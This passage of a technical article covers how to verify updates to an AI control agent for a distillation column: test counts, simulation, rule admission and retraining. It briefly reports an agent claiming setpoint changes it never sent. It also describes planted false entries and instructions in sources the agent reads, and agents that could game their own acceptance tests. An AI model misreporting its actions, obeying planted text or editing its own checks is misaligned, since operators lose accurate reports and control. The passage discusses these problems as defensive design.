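The credit is large at first. Without the old record, ten passed tests would only support a failure probability below 26%, although that is a 95% limit and the paper's figure is an expected value. The 90% belief contributes more of the credit than the ten tests do. The figure can't fall below 0.001 because the assessor hasn't ruled out that the old system fails exactly once in 1,000 demands and the new one is equally good. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs to know more about the old system, such as how likely it is to have no faults.

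Knowing more about the old system does not always reduce the number of tests needed, because doubt about whether the new system is at least as good can outweigh the benefit of the old record. In another case, the assessor has a complete distribution for the old system's failure probability, with an average of about one in 1,000. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, supporting a claim of about one failure in 8,800 demands takes 100,000 failure-free tests. The ordinary failure-free formula, at 99% confidence, requires only 40,394. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 tests support a stricter claim, which would require about 175,000 tests under the ordinary formula.

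Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's distribution as the starting point for the new one, even if the new one is certainly no worse. This choice is optimistic, though it looks cautious. In a system that is no worse, slightly bad possibilities may replace clearly bad ones, and these are harder to rule out because a slightly bad system can pass many more tests before failing.

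The paper describes its numbers as arbitrary and reports no known example of anyone putting a figure on $c$. For a bug fix, it suggests 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers who set out to reduce failures succeed more often than not. The case is stronger when engineers keep the old system and add an independent safety monitor, because any failure of the new system would also have been a failure of the old one, unless the monitor introduces faults of its own. For the column, this favours adding a monitor to a proven policy over retraining it, if either would solve the problem.

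For retraining, the operator could roughly estimate $c$ from the agent's own history. If 10 out of 12 earlier versions did at least as well as their predecessors in the full tests, $c$ would be about 0.83. This estimate does not apply if the plant has changed too. Littlewood and colleagues treat a move to a new environment much like the introduction of a new system, except that the assessor has to believe that the new environment is no harder than the old one. They mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4 and for which this belief turned out to be wrong. A fouled reboiler makes the column harder to control, so the old agent's record with clean tubes does not count as evidence in this way.

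In their follow-up paper, Salako and colleagues found that a short record for the old version can be worse than none. To reach 95% confidence in a failure probability below one in 100 million, a system assessed by itself needed 75.5 million failure-free runs. When the old version had only a short record, the new version needed more runs than that under every set of beliefs they compared. A longer record helped in most cases, but an extremely long one raised the required number again, because none of the sets of beliefs ruled out a new version that narrowly misses the requirement whenever the old one is excellent. They expect readers to find this absurd, and they treat such a result as a reason to check whether the assessor has left out relevant knowledge. They also warn against choosing whichever set of beliefs gives the most favourable answer.

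For the column, a few months of operation by the previous version probably don't usefully reduce the evidence the new version needs. A more practical approach is what Bishop and colleagues call *confidence bootstrapping*, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes for self-driving cars. A company deploys the cars in stages and uses the evidence so far to predict safe operation for a limited period ahead. Risk stays low at first, and each safe period strengthens the next prediction. The column's operator could similarly approve a new version for a day, then a week, then a month.

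### What simulation adds and what its errors take away

Simulation is the quickest way to rebuild the count after an update. If a simulated upset takes one minute of computing, 2,995 of them take about two days on one computer, or an hour on fifty. The simulator can also produce upsets that nobody would deliberately cause on a real column.

The resulting claim applies to the simulated plant. For the real one,

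$$P(\text{plant fails})\le P(\text{simulator fails})+P(\text{simulator passes, plant fails}).$$

Suppose engineers compare the simulator with the plant in 59 randomly chosen episodes and find none where the agent passes in the simulator but fails on the plant. According to the table, such false passes make up less than 5% of episodes. If the agent also passes 2,995 simulated scenarios, its failure probability on the plant is below $0.1\%+5\%=5.1\%$, with about 90% confidence because either of the two claims may be wrong. Fifty more comparisons with the plant would lower this total far more than another 30,000 simulated scenarios, which would barely change it. Strictly speaking, the comparisons need to use the agent version under test, since a different version would take the column through different states.

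Turning the simulator's error into a margin is often more efficient. If the highest simulated level differed from the real one by at most 0.8 points in comparable upsets, engineers could require the agent to stay within 4.2 points in the simulator. The retrained version that strayed 4.4 points in the recalibrated simulator would then fail.

The 299 scenarios support a failure probability only if engineers draw them at random from a stated range of conditions. Jiang and Yang make the same point about landing controllers, whose reliability depends on the winds and starting positions in the tests. Engineers can use a hand-picked list of difficult cases to find faults, but not to estimate a failure probability.

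Engineers can still give difficult conditions extra weight. For such stress testing not to understate the failure rate, Salako and colleagues require that the tests contain a larger share of the more failure-prone types of demand than real use does, and that the demands within each type be as varied as in real use. Suppose the column's agent fails on 0.1% of upsets at normal feed and 4% at high feed, and that 10% of real upsets happen at high feed. The true failure rate is then 0.49%, but a test with equal numbers of both types would show about 2%. The test becomes misleading if engineers are wrong about which type is harder. An agent retrained mainly on high feeds might fail more often at 80 tonnes, and a test with few low-feed scenarios would understate its failure rate.

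### Scenarios that resemble one another

The formula $(1-p)^n$ applies only to independent scenarios. If engineers take one recorded feed upset and create ten versions with slightly different temperatures, the agent will probably pass all ten or fail all ten, so the ten results provide little more evidence than one.

A common rule of thumb for groups of $m$ similar scenarios, whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, is

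$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 300 scenarios fall into 30 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they are equivalent to about 55 independent scenarios. A perfect score then supports a failure probability below roughly 5%, rather than 1%. The operator rarely knows the correlation, so a cautious assessor would count each group once, which gives 30 scenarios and an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure probability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to the same problem.

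Similar tests of a single trained controller also can't show whether the training procedure is reliable. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) tests a learned controller after successive updates under 48 conditions. The paper describes these as local variations around one learned system, so even a very clear result would apply only to that neighbourhood. As evidence about the reliability of the learning procedure, it counts its two complete repetitions instead of the 48 conditions. Likewise, a thousand tests of one version wouldn't show that the column engineers' retraining procedure produces safe versions. To support that claim, they need results from many separately retrained versions.

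Running hours can be correlated too. The 840 hours at ENEOS Materials all fell in January and February, so they cover only part of one winter. On the column, a month at a steady feed of 95 tonnes adds 720 hours to the count but almost no evidence about operation at 118 tonnes. Engineers should therefore keep separate counts of hours for high feed, cold weather and a fouled reboiler.

### Deploy, fall back or reject

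Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a trained policy may control a continuous process. The operator first writes a contract that states the mix of conditions the policy will face, the highest acceptable failure probability (5% by default), the tolerated rate of false approvals (10%) and the fallback controller. The procedure then works as follows:

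1. A search program runs the policy in a simulator with different amounts of disturbance, such as sensor noise, delay and drift. Each run gets a score based on limit violations, the worst outcomes and recovery time. The program concentrates on conditions near the border between passing and failing, especially those that are likely under the contract.
2. A small neural network uses the results to estimate the policy's failure probability, $\hat p$.
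3. A safety margin $q$ allows for the network's errors. It comes from 500 other policies that the researchers classified as safe or unsafe in separate simulations. For at least 90% of them, the network underestimated the danger by no more than $q$.
4. The decision rule deploys the policy if $\hat p+q\le0.05$, rejects it if $\hat p>0.05$, and otherwise leaves the fallback controller in charge.

With a margin of 0.01, for example, the operator would deploy a policy with an estimated failure probability of 2%, use the fallback controller at 4.5% and reject the policy at 8%.

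The resulting bound is

$$P(\text{the rule deploys the policy and the policy is unsafe})\le0.10 ,$$

where an unsafe policy is one that fails more than 5% of the contract's scenarios. This is an average over many policies from the same source, and it does not mean that a deployed policy is safe with 90% probability. Suppose the rule deploys 20 out of 100 policies. The bound would still hold if 10 of those 20 were unsafe. And if only 8% of all policies were unsafe to begin with, an operator could deploy every one of them without breaking the bound.

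The bound also requires the new policy to be exchangeable with the 500 others. Jang and colleagues trained the 500 separately, using 18 combinations of settings and 28 random starting points. A plant that retrains version 7 from version 6 on its own logs, or submits only the best of twenty candidates, breaks this condition.

The tests of the procedure used two simulated processes. One was a company's detailed model of a paper machine, with 18 sensors and 3 actuators, where the weight of the paper had to stay within 2% of target and its moisture within 1.5%. The other was the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark based on a chemical plant, with 52 measurements, 12 adjustable variables and 21 types of disturbance. On average, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The procedure reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies, and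 the fallback controller covered the rest. Without the option to withhold a decision and use the fallback controller, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 16.4%.

DEPLOY-RL's search needed 152 simulated runs per policy, about half as many as two of the other methods. An operator with just one new version can instead test it on 153 randomly drawn scenarios, which is simpler and takes almost the same number of runs. If the agent fails in at most 3 of them, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that this version fails less than 5% of the time. That claim is more useful for a single column, and it doesn't require 500 other policies. The search, however, shows where the agent begins to fail, which helps to set the operating envelope.

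The bound no longer applies when the plant is outside the conditions in the contract. When conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the share of unsafe deployments rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At 30%, it reached 19.4%, almost twice the tolerated rate, and repeated recalibration reduced it to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues say that the operator should recalibrate or use the fallback controller when conditions are outside the contract. They also recommend shadow mode before deployment because all their guarantees apply only to the simulator.

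The failure-free test has the same limitation. If engineers drew the 299 scenarios for a clean reboiler, the 1% claim no longer applies once the reboiler fouls, and they have to draw new scenarios.

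## Adding rules, cases and procedures to the knowledge base

When a reboiler fouls, engineers clearly need new scenarios and another round of tests. Far more often, someone wants to add a sentence to the agent's files, such as a tip from an experienced operator, and it is less obvious what engineers have to retest.

Suppose the column's agent uses written rules, cases and procedures as well as its trained policy. A rule links a condition to a move. A case records a past upset, the moves someone made and the result. A procedure is a longer text, such as the steps for switching to another steam supply, which a language-model agent looks up when it seems relevant. People can read these entries and remove them one at a time, which they can't do with policy weights. But an entry's effect depends on the other entries, so nobody can judge that effect just by reading the entry.

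### A correct rule that makes the column less safe

The column's file starts with two rules:

1. If the level is more than 3 points above target, open the draw-off valve by 10 percentage points.
2. If the steam valve is more than 90% open, leave it there and control the level with the draw-off alone.

At each control step, the agent reads the file from the top and follows only the first rule that applies. If no rule applies, the trained policy moves the valves.

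A process engineer notices that rule 1 disturbs the next unit. At a feed of 90 tonnes an hour, she tries adding steam instead, and it works every time. She puts a third rule at the top of the file, which opens the steam valve by 3 percentage points if the level is more than 2 points above target. The rule is physically correct, because more steam boils off more liquid and lowers the level.

The new rule masks rule 1. Any level more than 3 points above target is also more than 2 points above it, so the agent never reaches rule 1. The new rule also overrides rule 2 whenever both apply, and opens the steam valve beyond 90%. Rule 2 still works when the level is near target, so a quick test of it would pass.

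Nobody notices this at 90 tonnes. At 118 tonnes with a fouled reboiler, the steam valve is already about 96% open. When the level rises, the agent opens the valve to 99%, then to 100%, and then keeps sending a command that has no effect. The draw-off doesn't change, and the level rises past 5 points. Both old rules are still in the file, and either would have used the draw-off.

Rules can contradict each other when they have no fixed order, as in a folder of procedures. For example, with the steam valve 92% open and the level 2.5 points high, rule 2 forbids what the new rule requires. A conventional program might follow whichever rule it loaded last, while a language model might not follow the same rule every time.

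Moving the new rule to the bottom of the file would solve the problem here, because the rule would then apply only when the level is between 2 and 3 points high and the steam valve is no more than 90% open. But new rules can't always go at the bottom, because a rule that corrects an older one would never apply.

### The admission procedure

An operator can catch most such problems by putting every new entry through the same steps:

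1. **Propose.** The author writes down the entry, its source and its scope. The engineer tested her rule only at 90 tonnes with the steam valve about 60% open, so its scope might be feeds below 100 tonnes and valve openings below 80%.
2. **Check for conflict.** Someone looks for conditions in which the new entry and an old one both apply but call for different moves.
3. **Replay stored cases.** Engineers run the agent on past upsets with and without the entry, and list every command that changes.
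4. **Simulate.** The agent controls the simulated column with the new entry in place, including at the edges of the operating envelope.
5. **Approve.** Someone other than the author signs, with the results of the earlier steps at hand.
6. **Release.** The whole knowledge base gets a new version number, because the tests covered this combination of entries.
7. **Watch.** Engineers count how often the entry applies and check what the level does afterwards.
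8. **Expire or withdraw.** The entry lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, and the operator can remove it earlier.

A program can do much of the conflict check if the rules have numerical conditions. Let $c_i(x)$ mean that rule $i$ applies in state $x$, let $u_i(x)$ be the move it demands, and let $E$ be the operating envelope. Rules $i$ and $j$ conflict if

$$\exists\,x\in E:\quad c_i(x)\wedge c_j(x)\wedge u_i(x)\neq u_j(x).$$

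In words, there is at least one permitted state in which both rules apply and their moves differ. For rule 1 and the engineer's rule, the program would immediately find such a state, for example a level 3.5 points high. Checking a new rule against a file of 200 takes only 200 comparisons, but if nobody has ever checked the file itself, that takes another 19,900. Some conflicts are intentional, since an exception has to conflict with the rule it limits, so the author should state which entry takes precedence.

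This check misses rules that cause problems by acting one after the other. One rule might add steam when the level is high and another might remove it when the level is low, so the level swings between high and low. Because the rules' conditions never overlap, the problem shows up only in the simulation.

When an agent retrieves text, a new entry can also keep it from seeing an old one, even if the two don't conflict. If the agent looks up the five entries that best match the situation, a new entry that matches better than the fifth pushes it off the list. This could matter a good deal, because Joo and Kim's agents scored worse without a relevant lesson in their text and seldom went looking for it. During the replay, engineers should record which entries the agent retrieved as well as what it did, and repeat each case several times because a language model's answers vary.

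Version numbers work better if each entry also has a permanent identifier. Song recommends never renumbering rules. A retired rule keeps its identifier and its replacement gets a new one, so old tests and logs still refer to the right text.

Removing an entry requires the same checks as adding one. If engineers delete a rule from the top of the column's file, the rules below it start to apply in states they may not have handled for months.

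### Two published versions of the procedure

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) sets out ten criteria for systems in which several AI components work under a central control layer. The criterion on incremental knowledge evolution requires every update to be versioned and reversible. Each update goes through seven stages: propose, validate, simulate, approve, apply, anchor and monitor. Anchoring makes the new version the fixed reference for later decisions and audits.

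In a hypothetical example, a clinician wants to link a rare autoimmune disease to a newly discovered biomarker. Reviewers look for conflicts with existing rules, and the system then applies the changed rule to five years of past patients to see whether false alarms increase. If alerts rise sharply after the release, the system pauses the update and returns to the previous version.

Five years of patient records test this diagnostic rule better than five years of plant data would test a rule for the column. The patients' blood results would have been the same under either version of the rule, but a replay of plant data is informative only up to the first move that the new rule would have changed. The seven stages also don't include setting an expiry date for each entry, which a plant needs because many entries are true only until the next repair.

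Guidance from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States is closer to a plant's situation because the laboratory's agents operate physical equipment. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on language-model agents at the laboratory's Advanced Photon Source, where researchers use intense X-rays to study materials. Before an experiment, an agent may look up earlier procedures and results. During the experiment, it may adapt within approved bounds. Afterwards, it may propose new memories or skills based on the recorded decisions, corrections and failures. A proposal becomes authoritative only after evaluation, expert review, versioning and approval, and there must be a way to roll it back.

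Du and colleagues also distinguish an agent's memory of past sessions from the facility's shared knowledge. Neither the agent's memory of something nor its own account of it is enough to add it to the shared knowledge. A plan, a remembered approval or the agent's statement that it completed a task must not replace the actual record of execution or authorisation. In Joo and Kim's trials, an agent reported five setpoint changes that it had never sent. If it had saved them as successful cases, agents in later runs would have learned from changes that never happened.

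A note about the column that reads "more steam cured the high level on 12 May" should be stored as a case only if the valve log shows that the steam valve opened further and the level gauge shows that the level then fell. Someone should also check the feed record, since the level may have fallen because the feed flow dropped.

### Attaching each correction to the rule that erred

People who maintain large rule files met these problems long before language models. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes several systems with hand-written rules in which it was difficult to manage interactions between rules and keep them consistent. One answer, ripple-down rules, came out of research at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, where a medical expert system had become hard to maintain.

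An expert adds a rule only when the system gets a case wrong. The new rule becomes an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer, and the system checks it only after that rule has applied. The system stores the case that prompted the correction. When an expert later adds another exception, the system compares the new case with the stored one, and the expert has to pick a feature that differs between them.

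The engineer could have added her steam rule this way. Rule 1's stored case is an upset at 118 tonnes, with the steam valve 96% open and the level 3.5 points high. Her new case is at 90 tonnes, with the valve 60% open and the level 3.2 points high. If she writes "except when the level is less than 4 points high", the exception also covers the stored case, and the system prompts her for a better condition. The exception "except when the steam valve is less than 80% open" doesn't cover the stored case, which still gets the draw-off. Rule 2 is unaffected because the agent reaches the exception only through rule 1.

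According to the book *Ripple-Down Rules*, people justify their conclusions rather than explain how they reached them. The method therefore asks experts for a reason that holds in the case at hand rather than a rule that is right everywhere.

Ripple-down rules have a long record in chemical pathology, where laboratories analyse blood and other samples. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, a system that wrote comments on test results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A pathology registrar built about 2,000 rules, only about 200 of them before routine use began. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked the comments. It went out of use because a new hospital information system couldn't exchange cases with it.

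Its successors are much larger. Pacific Knowledge Systems, which members of the PEIRS group founded, has more than 800 knowledge bases in use at over 90 sites, and they help to produce over 28 million patient reports a year. More than 80% of its customers' patient-specific reports go out without human validation. The largest knowledge base has about 16,000 rules. In one with 3,000 rules, staff spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year of an eight-year record. The total is roughly 100 hours at most, or about two minutes per rule, which agrees with the company's median of a minute or two. Compton, Peters and colleagues found from the company's logs that experts could still add knowledge very quickly whatever the size or age of the knowledge base (*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*).

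This is good evidence that a rule base can grow for years without becoming unmanageable. It is weaker evidence of how often the added rules were right. Many of the figures come from the company, and Paul Compton, one of the method's inventors, owns a small share of it.

Ripple-down rules have since spread to retail websites, drug advice for pharmacists, workflow software and diagnostic advice on system alerts. Researchers at IBM compared them with a decision tree, another statistical learning method and a commercial tool for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on data from the region used for training, but ripple-down rules did much better on data from all of India, presumably because an expert's rules reflected what an address should look like. None of the applications that the appendix describes in detail controls a physical process.

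This method is not enough for a control agent, because a changed valve move takes the column into different states, where other rules apply. The stored cases also don't cover every situation. The engineer's exception handles both of her cases well, but with the level 4.8 points high and the steam valve 70% open, 3 more percentage points of steam are probably too little. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that a system should recognise when a case is beyond its competence and ask for help. The agent could call the control room when a rule applies at a level higher than any in its stored cases.

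### Repairing a rule list one edit at a time

Ripple-down rules depend on an expert who spots the error. Garrone (2026), in *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, examines how much a fixed procedure can do without unrestricted human judgement. In this protocol, the controller is a finite list of rules and logs an explanation for its decisions. Yes-or-no tests of the controller's behaviour, called diagnostic predicates, detect failures. For the column, one such test might be "the steam valve changed direction more than ten times in an hour".

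Each type of failure leads to a predefined edit that adds a rule, deletes a rule or changes a rule's priority. The repaired controller then runs in simulations that were not used to choose the repair. These simulations use either new random seeds, which produce different random events, or copies of the same starting state, so that the old and new controllers face the same situation.

Garrone tested the protocol on a simplified inventory problem, in which a business with limited money has to decide how much stock to order. The experiments had three outcomes:

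| Outcome in the inventory problem | Comparable situation on the column |
|---|---|
| No single rule edit could repair failures caused by a lack of resources | The steam valve is fully open, and no rule can add capacity |
| Some edits helped but broke a threshold or guardrail, so the protocol rejected them | A new rule keeps the level within 5 points but uses 6% more steam per tonne, above the permitted 2% |
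| One edit repaired orders that had begun to swing widely, and the protocol accepted it | Engineers restore a limit on how fast the draw-off valve moves |

The accepted repair was easy to find because Garrone had caused the failure by removing a smoothing rule, so a single edit could fix it. Real faults may need several coordinated edits, and the inventory problem doesn't show how often one edit would be enough in a plant. The two outcomes without a repair are at least as useful, because finding that no edit on the list fixes a failure saves engineers from adding rules to compensate for a fouled reboiler.

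Limiting repairs to one edit also keeps the search small. A list of 20 rules allows 20 deletions and 361 ways to move one rule to another position. If engineers prepare 50 candidate rules, there are 1,050 ways to insert one of them. A fast simulator could test all 1,431 edits overnight, but the best edit then has to pass simulations that the search didn't use.

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses a similar separation for rule lists written by a language model. The researchers split the held-out problems into a validation set, which they looked at while improving their prompts, and a test set for the main results. PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, verifies the rule lists, and a list counts as not verified if its check takes longer than 900 seconds. The column's operator should treat an unfinished conflict check the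 same way.

### Changes that need no new verification

Engineers can prove in advance that some changes will preserve a property. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) studied agents whose plans are finite-state automata. An automaton has a limited number of states, a set of permitted actions in each state, and conditions for moving between states. Before the agents start work, a model checker searches all reachable states and either confirms a property, such as "the agent never deletes a user's file", or produces a counterexample. The agents then adapt their plans with learning operators, which change the automaton's transitions and their conditions in standard ways.

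Gordon proved that certain operators always preserve certain classes of properties, so nobody has to verify those properties again after such a change. Counterexamples show that other operators can break a property. For these, Gordon provides incremental algorithms that recheck only what the change could have affected. In tests, one of them was up to half a billion times faster than checking everything from scratch. This speed matters when several agents work together, because their joint plan grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with ten states each have up to 1,000 joint states, and ten such agents have up to ten billion.

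The idea is easiest to see when a change only removes options. Suppose the column's plan permits three actions in the state "level high": open the draw-off, add steam or wait. The model checker has confirmed that no permitted sequence of actions ever closes the draw-off while the level is high. If the agent learns to stop waiting, every sequence that remains was already permitted, so the property still holds. In symbols, if $L(S)$ is the set of action sequences that plan $S$ permits, then

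$$L(S')\subseteq L(S)\ \text{ and every sequence in } L(S) \text{ satisfies } P\ \Rightarrow\ \text{every sequence in } L(S') \text{ satisfies } P.$$

An operator who wants to skip re-verification on these grounds should check several conditions:

- The plan really is a finite automaton, and someone has verified the property on the version before the change.
- There is a proof for this particular combination of operator and class of properties.
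- The agent can always take another step. If the change leaves it stuck in a state, it will never do anything it was supposed to do later.
- The states and conditions still mean the same thing. If a new gauge changes what counts as "level high", the old proof is about a different plan.

Most learned policies and all free-text procedures fail the first condition. Deleting a rule from the column's ordered file doesn't count as removing an option either, because the rules below it can then produce moves the agent never made before.

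Gordon's properties also describe sequences of actions, and the plans leave out how the agent chooses among its permitted actions. A proof that the agent opens the draw-off whenever the level is high doesn't show that the level then falls. To prove that the level stays within 5 points, engineers would have to include the column's behaviour in the model, and fouling could make that model wrong. The method seems best suited to interlocking steps, such as "never add steam before confirming that the feed is on". Engineers would still need the column's simulations to check the level.

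### False and planted entries

An entry can pass every software test and still be false. Suppose someone adds this note: "The level gauge reads 4 points high. Subtract 4 before acting." If the gauge is accurate, the agent will hold the true level 4 points above target while calculating that the level is on target. With normal variation of up to 2.4 points, the level can reach 6.4 points above target.

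Simulation can't show whether the note is true. The agent passes if the simulated gauge reads 4 points high, as the note claims, but breaks the limit if the gauge is accurate. Only a technician's independent measurement can show which simulation matches the plant. Even a true note becomes false when someone recalibrates the gauge, so it should expire at the next calibration.

Most false entries are probably honest mistakes, but anyone who can write to a source the agent reads, such as a logbook, a supplier's manual or a web page, can also plant one on purpose. The planted text may contain an instruction as well as a false fact. The example contract in Song's method forbids the agent to follow instructions embedded in submitted text, and the method turns every known threat into a test that the agent must pass in all trials. The column's engineers could write in a test copy of the logbook that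 the supervisor has approved feeds of up to 130 tonnes. The agent passes if the fallback controller still takes over at 120.

Kang and colleagues require a ledger that reveals tampering, which helps establish who changed an entry and when. It does not protect against a false entry that someone submits in the normal way, because the ledger preserves false entries just as it does true ones.

Deleting a false entry may not be enough. The agent may have acted on it for months and stored the results as new cases, and engineers may have retrained the policy on the same data. Each case should therefore record the version of the knowledge base in use at the time, so that engineers can find everything the false entry influenced and decide what to discard.

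### Keeping the acceptance criteria out of the agent's reach

If an agent can edit the tests for the lessons it proposes, it can easily get them accepted. A learning component must therefore not be able to change the criteria for accepting its own changes.

*VReAct* (2026), a design for checking language-model agents, counts a check as verification only if the verdict is binding and comes from a component other than the one that produced the work. Each check covers a single level of the specification, so that a rejection shows where the problem is. After a set number of rejections, the system gives no answer and names the level that failed. For the column, the agent could be required to drop a lesson after three rejections and report which check the lesson failed. Without a limit, the agent could keep rewording the lesson until one version passed by luck. These checks cover one piece of work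 at a time, and *VReAct* claims no formal guarantee about everything an agent might do.

An agent shouldn't classify its own changes either. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for validating and repairing AI-generated workflows, the runtime itself determines whether each proposed repair can be undone and blocks repairs that would cross an irreversible boundary. Similarly, the column's agent should not decide that its new rule is minor and needs only targeted tests. Song uses a separate contract for the process that changes an agent, and a contract must pass review to count as approved, whoever wrote it.

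On the column, the agent should have no write access to the 5-point limit, the warning value, the regression test set, the simulator, the conflict checker or the list of approvers. If the agent chooses which upsets to store as cases, it can still make the replay easier by leaving out the ones it handled badly. A separate program should therefore store every upset in which the level strayed more than 4 points from target.

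An engineer whose new rule fails a test may wrongly conclude that the test is at fault. Sometimes the test is wrong, and the correction should then be a separate change that someone else approves. Engineers then run the current version of the agent on the corrected test before anyone resubmits the new rule.

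## Retraining the policy and widening its operating envelope

Retraining is harder to undo than adding a rule, because nobody can later remove the effect of one bad week of data from the weights. Engineers can restore an earlier version, but they then lose everything the agent has learned since. They therefore have to control which data go into training and test the resulting policy.

### Which plant data may enter training

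The Liaison Council's checklist covers whether developers can keep inappropriate data out of the training, such as outliers and data from a different population than the original training data. It also covers whether they monitor for update data outside the assumed range. On the column, engineers would leave out start-ups, trip tests, hours with a faulty gauge and periods with a different feedstock. Data from before and after a reboiler cleaning can be combined only if the policy receives some measure of fouling as an input. Otherwise, it learns a compromise between the fouled and clean states.

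Outliers need more care. The level's standard deviation at approval was 0.7 points, so deleting everything beyond three standard deviations removes every reading more than 2.1 points from target. The agent would then have no examples of recovering from a high level, which is the skill it most needs. Engineers should exclude readings only for problems with the measurement, never because the level was bad. The council also wants developers to have a reason for removing outliers, and to keep the errors and unusual cases that appear only in operation.

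Each record should state whether an operator, the fallback controller or a specific version of the agent was moving the valves at the time. Engineers also have to keep the withheld test scenarios, and the plant records they are based on, out of the training data.

### Data from the agent's own control

Even clean data can mislead if the agent was in control when the plant recorded them. The agent adds steam when the level rises, so a wide-open steam valve and a high level often appear together in the log. A learning program that looks only for correlations could conclude that steam raises the level, when steam lowers it.

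The log also covers few alternative actions. If the agent always opens the draw-off by 10 percentage points when the level is 3 points high, the log has no data on what 5 or 15 would have done. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the errors that can result when a program learns from a fixed set of data like this. The program may have to extrapolate to estimate the future reward of rarely tried actions. Because it calculates the value of one state from the estimated value of the next, an error can spread through the whole policy. A program that searches for the best action is also likely to pick one whose value it has overestimated.

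A common remedy is to keep the new policy close to actions that the data support. This prevents wild guesses but limits how much the agent can improve. Another remedy is to collect more varied data. During steady running, engineers could add small random moves of up to 1 percentage point to the steam valve, which would separate the effect of the steam from the agent's reaction to the level. Data from crews practising manual control are also useful, because operators move the valves differently from the agent.

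### Forgetting winter while learning summer

The column's agent uses the same weights all year, so retraining it on data from June to August can make it perform worse in winter, when the column loses more heat and needs more steam. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and plant staff may not notice it until the first cold night.

The simplest remedy is replay, mixing old data with the new during training. *Replay-Driven Continual Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things* (Sen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on three machining tasks: detecting abnormal vibrations in computer-controlled (CNC) machining, predicting tool wear in broaching (cutting slots in jet-engine discs), and predicting how long a tool for making piston rods would last. The data arrived in five batches. The researchers trained a model on the first and updated it with each later one, replaying none,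 20%, 60% or all of the old data.

The table gives the scores after the last update. The F1 score for anomaly detection runs from 0 to 1. The other two tasks are scored by R², where 1 means perfect predictions and a negative value means predictions worse than always guessing the average.

| Task and data | No replay | 20% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNC vibrations, old data (F1) | 0.485 | 0.644 | 0.630 | 0.751 |
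| CNC vibrations, new data (F1) | 0.689 | 0.830 | 0.784 | 0.904 |
| Piston rods, old data (R²) | −0.180 | 0.335 | 0.394 | 0.379 |
| Piston rods, new data (R²) | 0.409 | 0.309 | −0.032 | −0.237 |
| Broaching, old data (R²) | −0.841 | 0.805 | 0.809 | 0.891 |
| Broaching, new data (R²) | −54.6 | −82.8 | −52.1 | −56.4 |

The closest parallel to the column's summer came earlier in the CNC task, when two consecutive batches contained almost no abnormal vibrations. The score on old data fell to 0.005 and then 0.002 without replay, compared with 0.659 and then 0.571 with 20% replay.

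Sen and colleagues conclude that 20% replay is adequate. That fits the piston-rod results, where more replay made the model worse on new data, but in the last CNC batch full replay gave the best score on both old and new data. In the broaching tests, wear kept growing beyond anything in the training data, and no amount of replay helped the model predict it. Replaying data from feeds of up to 120 tonnes an hour would likewise not teach the column's agent how to run at 130.

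These were prediction models. When a controller forgets, its bad moves also take the plant into unfamiliar states. The study also picked the replayed data at random. If the column had ten upsets at high feed last year, a random 20% would contain about two of them. Replaying all the upsets and a random sample of the quiet hours would be better.

Some methods replay synthetic data instead, which avoids storing the originals. In *Continual Learning at the Edge*, García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues (2025) used one in a system for a Spanish cheese factory that runs on a small computer and predicts whether the cheese will have the right hardness. They trained the system on 317 samples and tested it on 50 production runs, simulating the installation with factory data because they could not yet install it in the plant. It raised an alarm in 17 of the 24 defective runs and in 4 of the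 26 good ones. The results do not include a version without replay, so it is unclear how much the synthetic data helped.

The column hardly needs synthetic records, because the real ones are small enough to store. Fifty signals recorded every minute for a year come to about 26 million numbers, or roughly 200 megabytes. Real records also let an investigator trace what the agent learned from, and synthetic ones may describe states that the column could never reach.

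Replay makes forgetting less likely, but only a test can show whether it happened. The regression test set therefore needs winter scenarios, and engineers have to run them even if they retrain in July. The council's checklist includes the question of whether any loss of performance after retraining is acceptable. The answer is fixed in advance for the 5-point limit, but the operator might accept 1% more steam in winter in return for 4% less in summer.

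### When a new policy may replace the old one

A better average in the tests can be luck. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed a stricter rule in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. One part of the data produces a candidate policy, and a separate part produces a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value, which is its expected total reward. The candidate replaces the baseline only if

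$$V_{\text{lower}}(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ V(\pi_{\text{baseline}}).$$

If the data can't support this, the baseline stays.

Suppose engineers run both versions of the column's agent in the simulator on the recorded feeds of 30 separate days. The new version saves an average of 2 kg of steam per tonne, with a standard deviation of 5 kg between days. If the days are independent and roughly normally distributed, the 95% lower bound on the saving is

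$$2-1.70\times\frac{5}{\sqrt{30}}\approx0.45\text{ kg},$$

so the new version passes. With only 10 days and the same average, the bound would be about −0.9 kg, and the baseline would stay.

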